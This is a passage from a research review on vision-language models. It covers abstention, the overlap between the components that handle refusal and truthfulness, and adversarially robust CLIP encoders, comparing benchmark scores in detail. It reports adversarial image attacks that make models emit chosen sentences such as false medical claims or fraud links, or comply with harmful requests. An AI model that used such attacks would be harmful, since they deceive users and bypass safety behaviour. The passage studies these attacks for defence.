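Better-targeted abstention seems possible. He and Chen trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to choose explicitly between answering and declining before it wrote its response, which raised its rate of correct choices from 56.7% to 86.3%. *Dr. No* (2026) adjusted internal features of a version of LLaVA-1.6 to encourage abstention. This worked better than a cautious prompt on all three sets of visual questions, especially when the question didn't fit the image or the answer choices didn't fit the question. But models without such changes still abstain poorly. In tests with spatial questions, *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) found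 no model that both declined more than 55% of the questions made unanswerable by a hidden object and was right more than 55% of the times it declined.

### Truthfulness and refusal in the same components

Safety training could also damage knowledge directly, if a model uses the same components to refuse and to produce true answers. Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, looked for such an overlap in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a text-only model. They changed its activations by increasing amounts to make false answers less likely. They measured its accuracy on held-out questions from TruthfulQA and how often it gave unsafe answers to harmful requests from two standard collections, AdvBench and StrongReject.

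| Strength | TruthfulQA accuracy | Unsafe answers, AdvBench | Unsafe answers, StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 14.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 13.8 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 15.6 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 20.2 | 27.9 | 40.9 |
| 4 | 23.0 | 68.7 | 61.3 |
| 5 | 26.1 | 74.8 | 66.5 |

When the change to the model's activations was applied at full strength, accuracy nearly doubled, but the model gave unsafe answers to most of the harmful requests. Small changes had little effect on accuracy or safety. Two published methods for making models more truthful also led to more unsafe answers, so the effect isn't limited to one technique. However, any large enough change to the activations might weaken refusal. Testing random changes of the same size would show how much of the effect is specific to truthfulness.

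To find the cause, Mahmoud and colleagues examined the model's attention heads, the parts of each layer that carry information from one token to another. They switched off one head at a time and compared how much the log-probabilities of a false answer and a true one fell. If the false answer's fell more, the head had been supporting that answer. They found the heads that support refusing a harmful request over complying with it the same way. Many heads were in both groups, and disrupting the 20 most important shared ones made the model give many more unsafe answers.

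Two features of the set-up could exaggerate the overlap. The refusal heads were found using harmful requests that the model had answered after the truthfulness change, which biased the search towards heads affected by that change. Both searches also used multiple-choice questions with the options A and B, so a head that helps the model pick a letter could appear in both groups even if it is unrelated to truth or refusal.

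If the overlap is real, changing one behaviour can disturb the other. Mahmoud and colleagues found that refusal declined when they increased truthfulness, but this doesn't show whether safety training has the reverse effect, making a model less truthful by teaching it to refuse. Shared heads make that possible, but the effect depends on how the training changes them. The study also provides no evidence about vision.

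The same paper suggests that the two functions can be separated. Mahmoud and colleagues fine-tuned the model on common-sense questions while keeping the updates from changing features specific to refusal. The model's average score on seven ordinary tasks rose from 67.2 to 75.1, and its score on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA rose from 34.8 to 36.5. Unsafe answers on AdvBench fell from 0.77% to 0.58%. Ordinary fine-tuning with the same kind of small added matrices gave a higher average of 76.4, but it raised unsafe answers to 2.88% and lowered the TruthfulQA score to 33.2. Refusal and false answers may involve the same heads, but they don't seem to depend on exactly the same features within them.

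Research on multimodal models suggests the same. *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* found that adding an image shifts a model's activations towards those produced by harmless requests, so the model treats harmful requests as safer than they are. Removing only the part of the shift related to safety made the model safer without reducing its general utility.

### When safety prompts improve accuracy

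Mahmoud and colleagues took their idea from Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025), whose *From Hallucinations to Jailbreaks* reported the opposite relationship in two multimodal models, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4. Measures against hallucination also made the models safer, and prompts meant to protect against harmful requests also made their answers more accurate. On HallusionBench, a test with illusions and misleading pictures, two such prompts raised LLaVA-1.5's score from 19.6% to 32.4% and 30.2%.

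Different starting accuracies explain the apparent conflict between this result and Qwen3-VL's losses under a cautious instruction. Qwen3-VL already answered most of its questions correctly, so it lost many points by declining them, whereas LLaVA-1.5 was wrong on four fifths of the HallusionBench items and had few correct answers to lose.

*ESC* describes HallusionBench as a set of yes-or-no questions, so guessing would normally get about half of them right, but LLaVA-1.5 scored far below that both before and after the safety prompts. The scoring may have rejected many of its answers because of their format. If so, the prompts could have raised the score by changing the format of the answers.

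Jin and colleagues also theorised that hallucination and harmful compliance come from the same shifts in attention. As evidence, they showed that training signals for the two behaviours pointed in very similar directions, with a similarity above 0.93, where 1 means identical. But they ran this test on 50 text prompts without images, so it doesn't show that the two behaviours are linked in how a model uses a picture. The mathematical argument is also weaker than it looks, because one of its two main results assumes that a weighting constant is close to zero and the other assumes that it is large.

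Jin and colleagues' safety results also don't fit well with those of Zhang and colleagues. They report that VCD, the decoding method against hallucination, cut LLaVA-1.5's harmful answers on one set of image requests from 82% to 31%. In MultiTrust-X, the same method did not improve the same model's resistance to jailbreaks, even when measured against the lower baseline implied by the task-level scores. The two studies used different requests, but a method that reliably made the model safer should have helped at least somewhat in both.

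## Replacing the vision encoder with one trained to resist attacks

A more robust vision encoder makes LLaVA-1.5 much harder to mislead with manipulated images, but worse at ordinary ones. With FARE, an encoder that Schlarmann and colleagues trained at a perturbation budget of 4/255, the model's score fell from 74.5 to 68.3 on VQAv2 and from 37.1 to 27.6 on TextVQA, which tests reading text in images. Under attack, the original model scored zero on both tests, while the version with FARE scored 30.5 on VQAv2 and 10.9 on TextVQA. Zhang and colleagues blame such losses on less detailed visual features. That explanation fits where the largest losses occur, but the losses may also arise because the rest of LLaVA was not retrained to use the new features, which did better than the original ones on some recent tests.

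### TeCoA, FARE and Sim-CLIP

All three methods start from the pretrained CLIP encoder and train it a little further on altered images. They differ in the target they set for those images' features.

TeCoA comes from *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (2022) and treats CLIP as a classifier. CLIP also has a text encoder, which turns a caption into features comparable with those of an image. To classify a picture, one writes a caption such as "a photo of a jar" for every possible class and picks the one whose features point most nearly in the same direction as the picture's. The measure of direction is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If $f_k(z)$ is the similarity between picture *z* and the caption for class *k*, then for a picture *x* of class *y* TeCoA minimizes

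$$\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; -\log \frac{e^{f_y(z)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(z)}}$$

Training searches for the change to a picture that makes the correct caption fit worst, then adjusts the encoder so that the caption fits the altered picture better. It uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes.

FARE also trains on ImageNet pictures but ignores their labels. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, $\phi_{\text{org}}$, and minimizes

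$$\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \|\phi(z) - \phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2^2$$

The frozen copy computes the target features from the clean picture *x*. Training then searches for the altered picture *z* whose features in the new encoder $\phi$ are furthest from that target, and adjusts $\phi$ to reduce the distance. If the loss reached zero, the new encoder would produce the original features for every training picture, altered or not, and LLaVA's performance on them would not drop. The procedure takes about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

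Schlarmann and colleagues give two reasons why TeCoA distorts the features more. First, its loss depends only on ImageNet's classes, so training can distort information that helps with other categories. Second, the loss doesn't depend on the length of the feature vector. If training changed a vector from (3, 4) to (6, 8), its direction and its cosine similarity with every caption would stay the same, although the squared distance between the two vectors is 25. LLaVA's projection layer uses the values themselves, so it would receive numbers twice as large as those it learned to convert.

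On 500 unaltered ImageNet pictures, TeCoA distorted the original encoder's features by an average squared distance of 293 and FARE by 48, with both trained at 4/255. When the pictures were altered, the average squared distance from the original features was 904 for the original encoder, 335 for TeCoA and 82 for FARE.

Hossain and Imteaj (2024), in *Sim-CLIP*, proposed a third target. The encoder processes both the clean and the altered picture, giving features $R_c$ and $R_p$, and training makes the two point in the same direction:

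$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\cos(R_p, \text{sg}(R_c)) + \cos(R_c, \text{sg}(R_p))\big]$$

Here sg ("stop-gradient") means that training treats those features as fixed in that term. Without it, the encoder could minimize the loss by giving every picture the same features.

This loss doesn't refer to the original encoder, and like TeCoA's it ignores length, so Sim-CLIP should suit an unmodified LLaVA less well than FARE does. Hossain and Imteaj report the opposite. In their tests at 4/255, LLaVA scored 122.3 on COCO captions with Sim-CLIP, 119.4 with FARE and 121.9 with the original encoder, so Sim-CLIP did not appear to reduce performance. But Schlarmann and colleagues measured only 102.4 for FARE at 4/255, and on MultiTrust-X the two encoders had almost the same truthfulness scores, both well below the original's. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) also includes two example pictures for which LLaVA produced identical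 captions with FARE and Sim-CLIP. It therefore seems doubtful that Sim-CLIP avoids the drop in performance.

### What the swap costs and what it protects

Schlarmann and colleagues put their encoders into the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 without retraining the rest of the model. Each cell in the table gives the score on ordinary images, followed in some cells by the score under attack at 4/255. Flickr30k is a second set of photographs to caption.

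| Test | Original | FARE, 2/255 | FARE, 4/255 | TeCoA, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions | 115.5 / 3.1 | 109.9 / 31.0 | 102.4 / 40.9 | 88.3 / 35.3 |
| Flickr30k captions | 77.5 / 1.0 | 71.1 / 17.5 | 61.6 / 22.8 | 48.6 / 19.5 |
| VQAv2 | 74.5 / 0.0 | 71.7 / 23.0 | 68.3 / 30.5 | 63.2 / 31.7 |
| TextVQA | 37.1 / 0.0 | 31.9 / 9.1 | 27.6 / 10.9 | 20.7 / 9.3 |
| POPE (F1) | 84.5 | 80.8 | 76.3 | 72.2 |
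| Science questions | 64.5 | 63.4 | 62.3 | 59.9 |

Training FARE at 2/255 instead of 4/255 roughly halved the drop in scores on ordinary images and kept at least three quarters of the score under attack. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) reports similar scores for LLaVA with FARE at 4/255 (67.8 on VQAv2, 27.1 on TextVQA and 77.8 on POPE), so the evidence for the drop comes from more than one group.

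Always answering "yes" on POPE already scores about 67, so the drop there is larger than it looks. FARE at 4/255 removed nearly half of LLaVA's advantage over that score. The drop on science questions may understate the damage, because each question comes with a written explanation of the relevant concept, which could help a model that perceives the picture poorly. This may weaken the conclusion Schlarmann and colleagues drew from that drop, that FARE leaves reasoning intact.

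Replacing the encoder raises average accuracy only if attacks are common. If a share *q* of all pictures is manipulated, the original model averages 74.5(1 − *q*) on VQAv2, and the version with FARE at 4/255 averages 68.3(1 − *q*) + 30.5*q*. The FARE version has the higher average when *q* is above about 17%, or one picture in six.

Schlarmann and colleagues also tested a potentially more harmful kind of attack, designed to make the model output an exact sentence, such as false medical information or a link to a fraudulent website. At 4/255, all 150 attempts succeeded against the original encoder, 3 against FARE trained at 2/255, and none against FARE trained at 4/255.

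The scores under attack are also for an attacker with full access to the model in use. LLaVA with FARE at 4/255 scored 105.3 on COCO pictures manipulated to fool the original LLaVA, about the same as on ordinary pictures. The original scored 3.1 on the manipulated pictures.

A robust encoder can block most of an attack's effect, but it does not make a model more likely to refuse harmful requests in general. With unmanipulated images, LLaVA complied with 12 of 40 harmful requests using the original encoder and 13 using FARE. With images manipulated at 16/255 to encourage compliance, it complied with 24 using the original encoder and 15 using FARE.

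### Fine detail and unfamiliar pictures

If robust encoders pass on less detail, scores should fall most on tasks that depend on small features. In relative terms, FARE at 4/255 lowered LLaVA's score by 26% on TextVQA, 21% on Flickr30k, 11% on COCO and 8% on VQAv2. The tasks ranked in the same order for the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, with losses from 26% on TextVQA down to 8% on VQAv2, and for OpenFlamingo, which connects the same CLIP encoder to a different language model, with losses from 22% to 5%. The pattern therefore seems to come from the encoder rather than the language model.

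Schlarmann and colleagues also used the encoders as classifiers without LLaVA, with captions representing the classes. These are some of their results, in percent.

| Pictures | Original | FARE, 4/255 | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech (many kinds of object) | 83.3 | 84.7 | none |
| STL-10 (ten kinds of animal and vehicle) | 99.3 | 96.0 | 3 |
| Oxford Pets (breeds of cat and dog) | 93.2 | 87.1 | 7 |
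| Stanford Cars (models of car) | 77.9 | 63.8 | 18 |
| CIFAR-10 (ten kinds, very small pictures) | 95.2 | 77.7 | 18 |
| Flowers (species) | 79.2 | 58.1 | 27 |
| FGVC (models of aircraft) | 31.8 | 22.0 | 31 |
| EuroSAT (land use from satellites) | 62.6 | 18.3 | 71 |

Accuracy held up well on broad categories such as "bird" or "truck", but not on models of aircraft or species of flower. It fell much more on CIFAR-10 than on STL-10, although the two datasets share nine of their ten categories. CIFAR-10's pictures are only 32 pixels wide, compared with 96 for STL-10, so the larger loss fits the idea that the robust encoder performs poorly when the evidence occupies few pixels.

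Pet breeds and satellite pictures fit this pattern less well. Telling breeds apart requires fine detail, but accuracy fell by only 7%. Satellite pictures are sorted into broad categories such as forest and motorway, yet most of the accuracy on them was lost. The choice of training images could explain both results, since ImageNet contains more than a hundred dog breeds but hardly any satellite pictures. It could also explain some of the loss on aircraft and flowers. FARE needs no labels, so one could test this by training it on aircraft or satellite pictures. If the losses shrank, robustness would conflict less with fine detail than these results suggest.

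LLaVA's captions with FARE also contain mistakes that have little to do with fine detail. In one example from Schlarmann and colleagues, LLaVA described two horses in the snow when it used the original encoder, but only one when it used FARE.

### Many weak cues

A theory from before multimodal models explains why adversarial training might lower accuracy. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes an artificial task in which a classifier must guess a label *y*, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The classifier is given one strong cue, which equals the label with probability *p*, and *d* weak cues. Each weak cue is a random number with mean *ηy* and standard deviation 1, where *η* is small.

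Suppose *p* is 0.95, *d* is 10,000 and *η* is 0.03. A single weak cue has the right sign only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time. A classifier trained only for accuracy should therefore rely on the weak cues.

An attacker who can shift every cue by up to 2*η*, or 0.06, can move the mean of the weak cues to 0.03 in the wrong direction. Their average then has the right sign only 0.13% of the time. The strong cue, at +1 or −1, is too large for such a shift to reverse, so a classifier that relies on it alone is right 95% of the time with or without an attack. In this example, robustness lowers ordinary accuracy by about 5 points.

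Tsipras and colleagues proved that no cleverer classifier escapes the trade-off. If a classifier is right at least 1 − *δ* of the time on ordinary examples, its accuracy under this attack is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

The bound follows from how attacked examples resemble ordinary ones. In 95% of attacked examples, the strong cue is right and the weak cues now point the wrong way. Each of these is indistinguishable from an ordinary example with the opposite label and a wrong strong cue, and such examples make up 5% of ordinary ones. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy errs on 1% of all ordinary examples, so it can err on at most a fifth of that 5%. It gets an attacked example of this kind right only if it would get the matching ordinary one wrong, so it gets at most a fifth of the 95% right, or 19%.

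The formula gives the same result, since 0.95/0.05 is 19 and 19 × 1% is 19%. Making the errors on examples where both cues agree would help the classifier less under attack. At 96% ordinary accuracy the limit rises to 76%, and at 95% it reaches 95%, the accuracy of the strong cue alone.

The theorem shows that such a trade-off can exist, but only for tasks where no robust cue is good enough, and reading is probably not one of them. People can still read "Paprika" on the jar after a change of 4/255, so the lettering itself is a robust cue. If an encoder loses it anyway, the cause may be the training or the size of the network. Tsipras and colleagues note that even where an accurate and robust classifier exists, current models may depend on fragile cues and lose accuracy without them.

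### Coarse and fine patterns

In photographs, the fragile cues seem to be partly fine patterns. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are slow changes in brightness that make up broad shapes, and high frequencies are rapid changes that make up texture and sharp edges. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Lopes and colleagues, 2019) found that ordinary networks can make good use of high frequencies. A network trained on ImageNet pictures filtered to leave only fine patterns that people can hardly see still classified more than half of such pictures correctly.

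Adversarial training made networks rely more on low frequencies, the gradual changes across an image. On CIFAR-10, it made a classifier much more resistant to high-frequency noise but less resistant to noise at the lowest frequencies. The classifier's accuracy rose from 56.8% to 80.2% on pictures distorted as if seen through rough glass, but fell from 90.0% to 72.6% on foggy pictures and from 96.3% to 87.3% on clean ones. If the training affects CLIP's encoder in the same way, the encoder's perception of the small letters on a spice jar should degrade before its perception of the jar's outline.

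The same experiments limit how much this can explain. Yin and colleagues also trained a network behind a filter that removed high frequencies, and it classified 92.4% of clean pictures correctly. Removing fine patterns therefore lowered accuracy by 4 points, while adversarial training lowered it by 9. Unless adversarial training discards far more than the filter did, most of its drop in accuracy must have another cause. The frequencies also didn't predict every result, since training on noise with the same frequencies as fog made a network worse at recognizing foggy pictures.

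### What robust features keep

More recent work has examined robust CLIP encoders directly, and some of it suggests that robust training doesn't simply make them worse. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) tested them on NIGHTS, a set of picture triplets for which people have said which of two pictures is more like a third. The pictures differ in things like pose, colour, shape and the number of items. The original CLIP encoder agreed with people on 81.7% of the triplets. The robust encoders, trained at 4/255, agreed more often (87.2% for FARE and 89.1% for TeCoA), although they had done worse than the original in LLaVA.

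However, judging how similar images are is a different task from describing them. An encoder can match people's judgements better by giving less weight to small differences that people overlook, but a model needs some of those differences to read a label. TeCoA also beat FARE on NIGHTS, even though it made LLaVA much worse, so NIGHTS scores are a poor guide to what a multimodal model can do with an encoder's features.

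The original encoders seem to contain much the same information about similarity as the robust ones, but weight it differently. When Croce and colleagues trained smaller versions of both further on the human judgements, the gap on one design shrank from 5.5 points to 1.2, with the original at 94.5% and FARE at 95.7%. On another design, the original finished 0.1 points ahead.

They also tried to reconstruct pictures from features alone, by starting with a grey image and adjusting it until its features matched. The original encoder produced meaningless noise, while the robust ones produced recognizable pictures with the right subjects and colours, and even small details such as text. These pictures are the most direct evidence that robust features can keep lettering, but they come from an encoder of a different design from LLaVA's, and a few legible examples don't show how often text survives.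 The noise shows that many meaningless images have nearly the same features as a real one in the original encoder, but it doesn't show that those features lack detail.

Robust features also correspond better to brain activity. In *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP*, Bok, Waseda and colleagues (2026) used brain scans of people looking at photographs to predict an encoder's features, then used the prediction to identify which photograph each person had seen. With FARE as the target, the first guess was right 13% more often than with the original CLIP. They also masked parts of each photograph and found that the two encoders depended on different regions, and they concluded that adversarial training reorganizes which features matter. Another possible explanation for the better predictions is that FARE's features contain less fine detail, which should make them easier to predict from coarse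 brain scans.

*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) also reports that text in an image can still mislead a robust CLIP encoder, so the encoder still encodes at least prominent lettering. The drop in TextVQA scores is therefore more likely to reflect weaker or altered information about small text than a complete loss of it.

### A mismatch with the rest of the model

LLaVA may lose some of these points because the rest of the model learned to work with the original encoder's features. Schlarmann and colleagues acknowledge this problem for TeCoA and suggest that retraining the connecting part would fix the changes in the features' length.

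Their own results give an idea of how much a mismatch can lower scores. The table shows LLaVA's average score on ordinary images across four tests, which are two captioning tests plus VQAv2 and TextVQA. The average was 76.2 with the original encoder.

| Method | Trained at 2/255 | Trained at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FARE | 71.1 | 65.0 |
| TeCoA | 61.6 | 55.2 |

Doubling the budget lowered the score by about 6 points with either method, and using TeCoA instead of FARE lowered it by about 10 at either budget. Robustness can't explain the 10-point difference, because TeCoA was no more robust than FARE on average. TeCoA probably scored lower because it distorts the features more.

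It is harder to say how much of FARE's own loss comes from distortion. FARE lost 11 points at 4/255. If the loss from distortion grows in proportion to the squared distance from the original features, the comparison with TeCoA implies that distortion accounts for about 2 of those points. If it grows in proportion to the distance itself, the figure is closer to 7. This calculation is rough, and either explanation could be the main one.

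A mismatch is more likely because FARE's loss uses only a single list of numbers summarizing the whole picture, while LLaVA uses the features of individual patches from the encoder's second-to-last layer. The loss doesn't directly preserve what those patches contain, and the label on a jar may hardly affect the summary. Schlarmann and colleagues tried including the patches in the loss and saw no improvement, so this is at best a partial explanation.

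The classification results don't involve LLaVA, but they can't settle the question because they depend on CLIP's text encoder, which also wasn't retrained to match the new image features. A fairer test of how much detail the encoders capture would be to train a new classifier for flowers or aircraft on each encoder's features and compare the two. The equivalent test for LLaVA would be to retrain it with the FARE encoder and see whether its TextVQA score recovers.

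## Training robust vision encoders from the start on large data

Most of the perception loss that FARE causes seems to be avoidable. *Double Visual Defense* trained an encoder from the start to resist manipulated images, using about a billion captioned pictures, instead of briefly adjusting it afterwards. LLaVA scored 45.1 on TextVQA with this encoder, compared with 46.1 with an ordinary one and 27.1 with FARE. A 2026 study suggests why the difference is so large. An already robust encoder's TextVQA score fell by half after further training on ImageNet's classes. A small loss remains even with the best robust encoders, and neither study had the baseline needed to measure it properly.

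### Robust training on a billion captions

An ordinary CLIP encoder learns by matching each image in a batch to its own caption. The new encoder, ΔCLIP, had the same task, but training first altered each image to make the match as hard as possible. If $t_k$ stands for the text encoder's features for caption *k* in the batch, the loss for image $x_i$ is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; -\log \frac{e^{\cos(\phi(x_i+\delta),\, t_i)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(\phi(x_i+\delta),\, t_k)/\tau}}$$

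Here τ is a learned number that sets how sharply the loss separates good matches from bad ones. A second term matches captions to images in the same way.

This is almost the TeCoA loss, but with captions in place of ImageNet's classes. If every possible caption has the form "a photo of a jar", the encoder can ignore the label on the jar of paprika without increasing the loss. But if the right caption mentions paprika and another caption in the batch mentions a jar of cumin, the lettering helps to tell them apart, so training encourages the encoder to preserve it.

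ΔCLIP trained in three stages, on images 112, 224 and then 336 pixels wide. The perturbation budget was 4/255 in the first two stages and 8/255 in the last. Half the captions came from the web, and a model wrote the other half. The encoder processed about 5.8 billion perturbed images, which took a week on a large cluster of Google TPUs. According to *Robust-LLaVA*, FARE makes only two passes through ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million images, so ΔCLIP processed over 2,000 times as many.

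The researchers then trained LLaVA-1.5 with the new encoder in the usual way. The table gives scores on ordinary images. For the last two columns, they also trained the rest of the model on manipulated images, at the budget shown.

| Test | Ordinary encoder | FARE | ΔCLIP | ΔCLIP, tuned at 4/255 | ΔCLIP, tuned at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 76.6 | 67.8 | 75.9 | 74.1 | 69.4 |
| GQA | 62.0 | 56.1 | 61.8 | 59.8 | 57.1 |
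| TextVQA | 46.1 | 27.1 | 45.1 | 44.5 | 38.9 |
| VizWiz | 54.1 | 55.4 | 52.2 | 53.9 | 53.8 |
| Science questions | 69.6 | 67.6 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 67.0 |
| POPE (F1) | 85.9 | 77.8 | 84.8 | 84.2 | 83.0 |

With ΔCLIP alone, no score fell by more than 2 points. The model was also much more robust with ΔCLIP than with FARE. Under attack at 4/255, it scored 59.6 on VQAv2 and 29.8 on TextVQA, compared with 30.5 and 10.2 with FARE.

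The 19-point gap between FARE and the ordinary encoder on TextVQA overstates how much FARE reduces the score, because FARE takes images 224 pixels wide and the other two encoders take images 336 pixels wide. In separate tests in the same paper, an ordinary encoder at 224 pixels scored 37.0 and FARE scored 26.2. FARE itself therefore seems to reduce the score by about 11 points, and lower resolution accounts for most of the other 8.

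ΔCLIP also did well at classification, where FARE had lost accuracy on fine distinctions. These results, in percent, are for ordinary pictures. OpenCLIP is another encoder without adversarial training, trained on a different public collection of captioned images.

| Pictures | Ordinary CLIP | OpenCLIP | FARE | ΔCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models of car | 79.4 | 89.6 | 63.8 | 91.7 |
| Models of aircraft | 33.3 | 25.0 | 22.0 | 40.3 |
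| Flower species | 78.2 | 75.6 | 58.0 | 77.0 |
| CIFAR-10 (very small pictures) | 94.9 | 94.7 | 76.3 | 95.1 |
| Land use from satellites | 61.4 | 62.3 | 18.2 | 37.8 |

An encoder can evidently be robust and still tell similar cars or flowers apart. Satellite pictures are an exception, since both ordinary encoders scored above 60 on them. On cars, OpenCLIP beat the original CLIP by 10 points without any adversarial training, which shows how much the training data matters. Some of ΔCLIP's good scores may therefore come from its data and hide a loss of accuracy from robust training.

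### Encoders of the same size

ΔCLIP is also larger than LLaVA's usual encoder. According to *Robust-LLaVA*, encoders of ΔCLIP's design have 632 million parameters, and those of the usual design have 304 million. Mądry and colleagues found that adversarial training works better on larger networks, so size could explain part of the result.

In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) removed this difference. They used AdvXLCLIP-L, a public encoder that was robustly trained on captioned web images and has the same design as LLaVA's usual encoder. They also retrained FARE and Sim-CLIP to accept 336-pixel images. Two of ΔCLIP's developers had earlier helped develop the AdvXL family, so the two studies are not fully independent evidence for this kind of training.

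The table gives averages over two captioning tests (COCO and Flickr30k) and four sets of visual questions. The attacked scores are for the strongest attack that Malik and colleagues tried, at 8/255.

| Encoder | Captions | Captions, attacked | Questions | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5 | 0.0 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| Sim-CLIP | 85.6 | 11.2 | 46.4 | 13.1 |
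| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |

AdvXLCLIP-L lost 4.2 points on captions and 2.7 on questions, while FARE lost 12.8 and 6.0. At equal size, robust training on captions thus lowered scores a third to a half as much as FARE did and gave much better protection.

On TextVQA, the ordinary encoder scored 42.9, AdvXLCLIP-L 39.0 and FARE 31.0. Each score is based on 500 images, which gives a margin of error of about 4 points, so the drop from 42.9 to 39.0 could be due to chance. But AdvXLCLIP-L scored lower than the ordinary encoder on all six tests, so it probably does perform slightly worse.

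AdvXLCLIP-H, the larger version with 632 million parameters, almost eliminated that drop. It scored 42.3 on TextVQA and averaged 100.0 on captions, nearly the same as the smaller ordinary encoder. ΔCLIP's close match with ordinary CLIP may also depend on its size.

### Whether retraining helps FARE

Retraining LLaVA with FARE would show whether its losses come from a mismatch with the rest of the model.

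Malik and colleagues seem to have done this, although their descriptions are inconsistent. They write that the models in their main comparison went through LLaVA's standard two-stage training, which adjusts the projection layer and the language model. Elsewhere they call FARE a "plug-and-play" baseline, a term for encoders inserted into a finished model. For another set of results that includes FARE, they state that they fine-tuned the full model with each encoder.

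FARE lowered the TextVQA score by 28% in the main comparison and by 26% in the other set. Schlarmann and colleagues had measured a 26% loss without any retraining. If the retraining took place as described, it did not help with reading, and a mismatch can't be the main cause of that loss. Retraining may have helped with captions, because the loss on COCO was 7% after full fine-tuning, compared with 11% in the original tests.

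The POPE results also suggest that FARE passes on less information. Half of POPE's questions concern objects that are present, so the F1 score *F* and the accuracy *A* together determine the share of those objects that the model finds:

$$R = \frac{F\,(1-A)}{1-F}$$

Malik and colleagues report an F1 of 77.1 and an accuracy of 80.2 with FARE, which means the model found about 66% of the objects in the pictures, compared with about 81% with the ordinary encoder. It wrongly reported 6 or 7% of absent objects with either encoder. By this calculation, the model missed more objects with FARE but didn't invent more, although both papers treat FARE's lower POPE score as a sign of more hallucination.

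### What fine-tuning on ImageNet removes

The most informative comparison in the 2026 study is between two encoders from the same family. AdvXLCLIP-H has had adversarial training only on captioned web images. AdvXL-H had the same kind of training, followed by adversarial training to classify ImageNet images. Each cell below gives LLaVA's score on ordinary images, followed by its score under a simpler attack at 4/255. OKVQA questions require outside knowledge as well as the image.

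| Test | AdvXLCLIP-H | AdvXL-H | Loss on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA | 42.26 / 32.10 | 20.96 / 14.94 | 50% |
| Flickr30k captions | 77.4 / 63.9 | 59.5 / 49.4 | 23% |
| COCO captions | 122.7 / 109.7 | 106.3 / 92.1 | 13% |
| OKVQA | 54.9 / 46.5 | 51.2 / 39.4 | 7% |

Both encoders are robust, so robustness alone can't explain why only one reads badly. The extra round of training didn't improve protection either, since AdvXL-H also did worse under attack on all four tests. AdvXLCLIP-H read manipulated pictures better than AdvXL-H read ordinary ones.

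Both encoders in this comparison are robust, and they differ mainly in the training on ImageNet. Yet the losses on the first three tests fall in the same order as FARE's, which had looked like evidence that robust encoders discard fine detail. Object recognition declined much less than reading. AdvXL-H scored 82.0 on POPE, above FARE's 77.1, but was 10 points behind FARE on TextVQA. One would expect this if training on object classes preserves information about objects but neglects lettering.

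*Robust-LLaVA* also tested LLaVA with an encoder that had no adversarial training and had only learned to classify ImageNet pictures, first with a larger set of classes and then with the usual 1,000. The model scored 106.5 on COCO, close to AdvXL-H's score, but only 11.2 on TextVQA. A non-robust encoder can therefore also be poor at reading text. However, this encoder had never been trained on captions, so it may never have learned to read, whereas AdvXL-H apparently lost that ability.

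The AdvXL comparison applies more closely to TeCoA, which trains on ImageNet's labels and lost more than FARE on TextVQA. FARE does not use the labels, so the comparison does not directly explain its drop in performance. That drop probably comes from the narrow range of ImageNet's images, together with a training loss that covers only a summary of each image.

The two AdvXL encoders could also differ in input resolution, which strongly affects how well they read text. A more complete experiment would further train one copy of AdvXLCLIP-H on ImageNet without attacks and another on captioned images with attacks. If only the ImageNet rounds harmed reading, that would show that the harm comes from training on ImageNet rather than from the attacks.

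The same comparison shows that a classification test can overlook an encoder's ability to read. Malik and colleagues devised a quick test to predict which encoders would work well in LLaVA. They learned a matrix that converts a robust encoder's features into CLIP's, then measured how well the converted features classified manipulated images. AdvXL-H did well on this test but lost half of its family's TextVQA score. The test uses datasets of objects, pets and human actions, which can be classified without reading.

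*Robust-LLaVA*, published in February 2025 by a group with the same lead researcher as the 2026 paper, tested the AdvXL encoders only with ImageNet fine-tuning. The largest, AdvXL-G, scored 24.3 on TextVQA, compared with 33.4 for FARE and 44.1 for the ordinary encoder. Those results alone suggested that large-scale robust training made models worse at reading text in images. The 2026 paper added the versions without ImageNet fine-tuning, which changed that conclusion. Some of its appendix tables repeat the 2025 results, so agreement between the two papers there is not a replication.

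### Training the rest of the model on manipulated images

Both studies also tried adversarial instruction tuning, which applies adversarial training in the second stage of LLaVA's training. For each example, a search alters the picture to make the target answer as unlikely as possible, and the model then learns to give that answer from the altered picture.

Tuning ΔCLIP at 4/255 caused little loss of perception. Tuning at 8/255 brought much of the loss back, with TextVQA falling from 45.1 to 38.9 and VQAv2 from 75.9 to 69.4, but it raised the VQAv2 score under attack at 8/255 from 41.1 to 52.4. Attacks that altered images by up to 16/255 to make the model produce an exact sentence succeeded in 55% of attempts against ΔCLIP alone, about 3% after the strongest tuning, and 65% against FARE.

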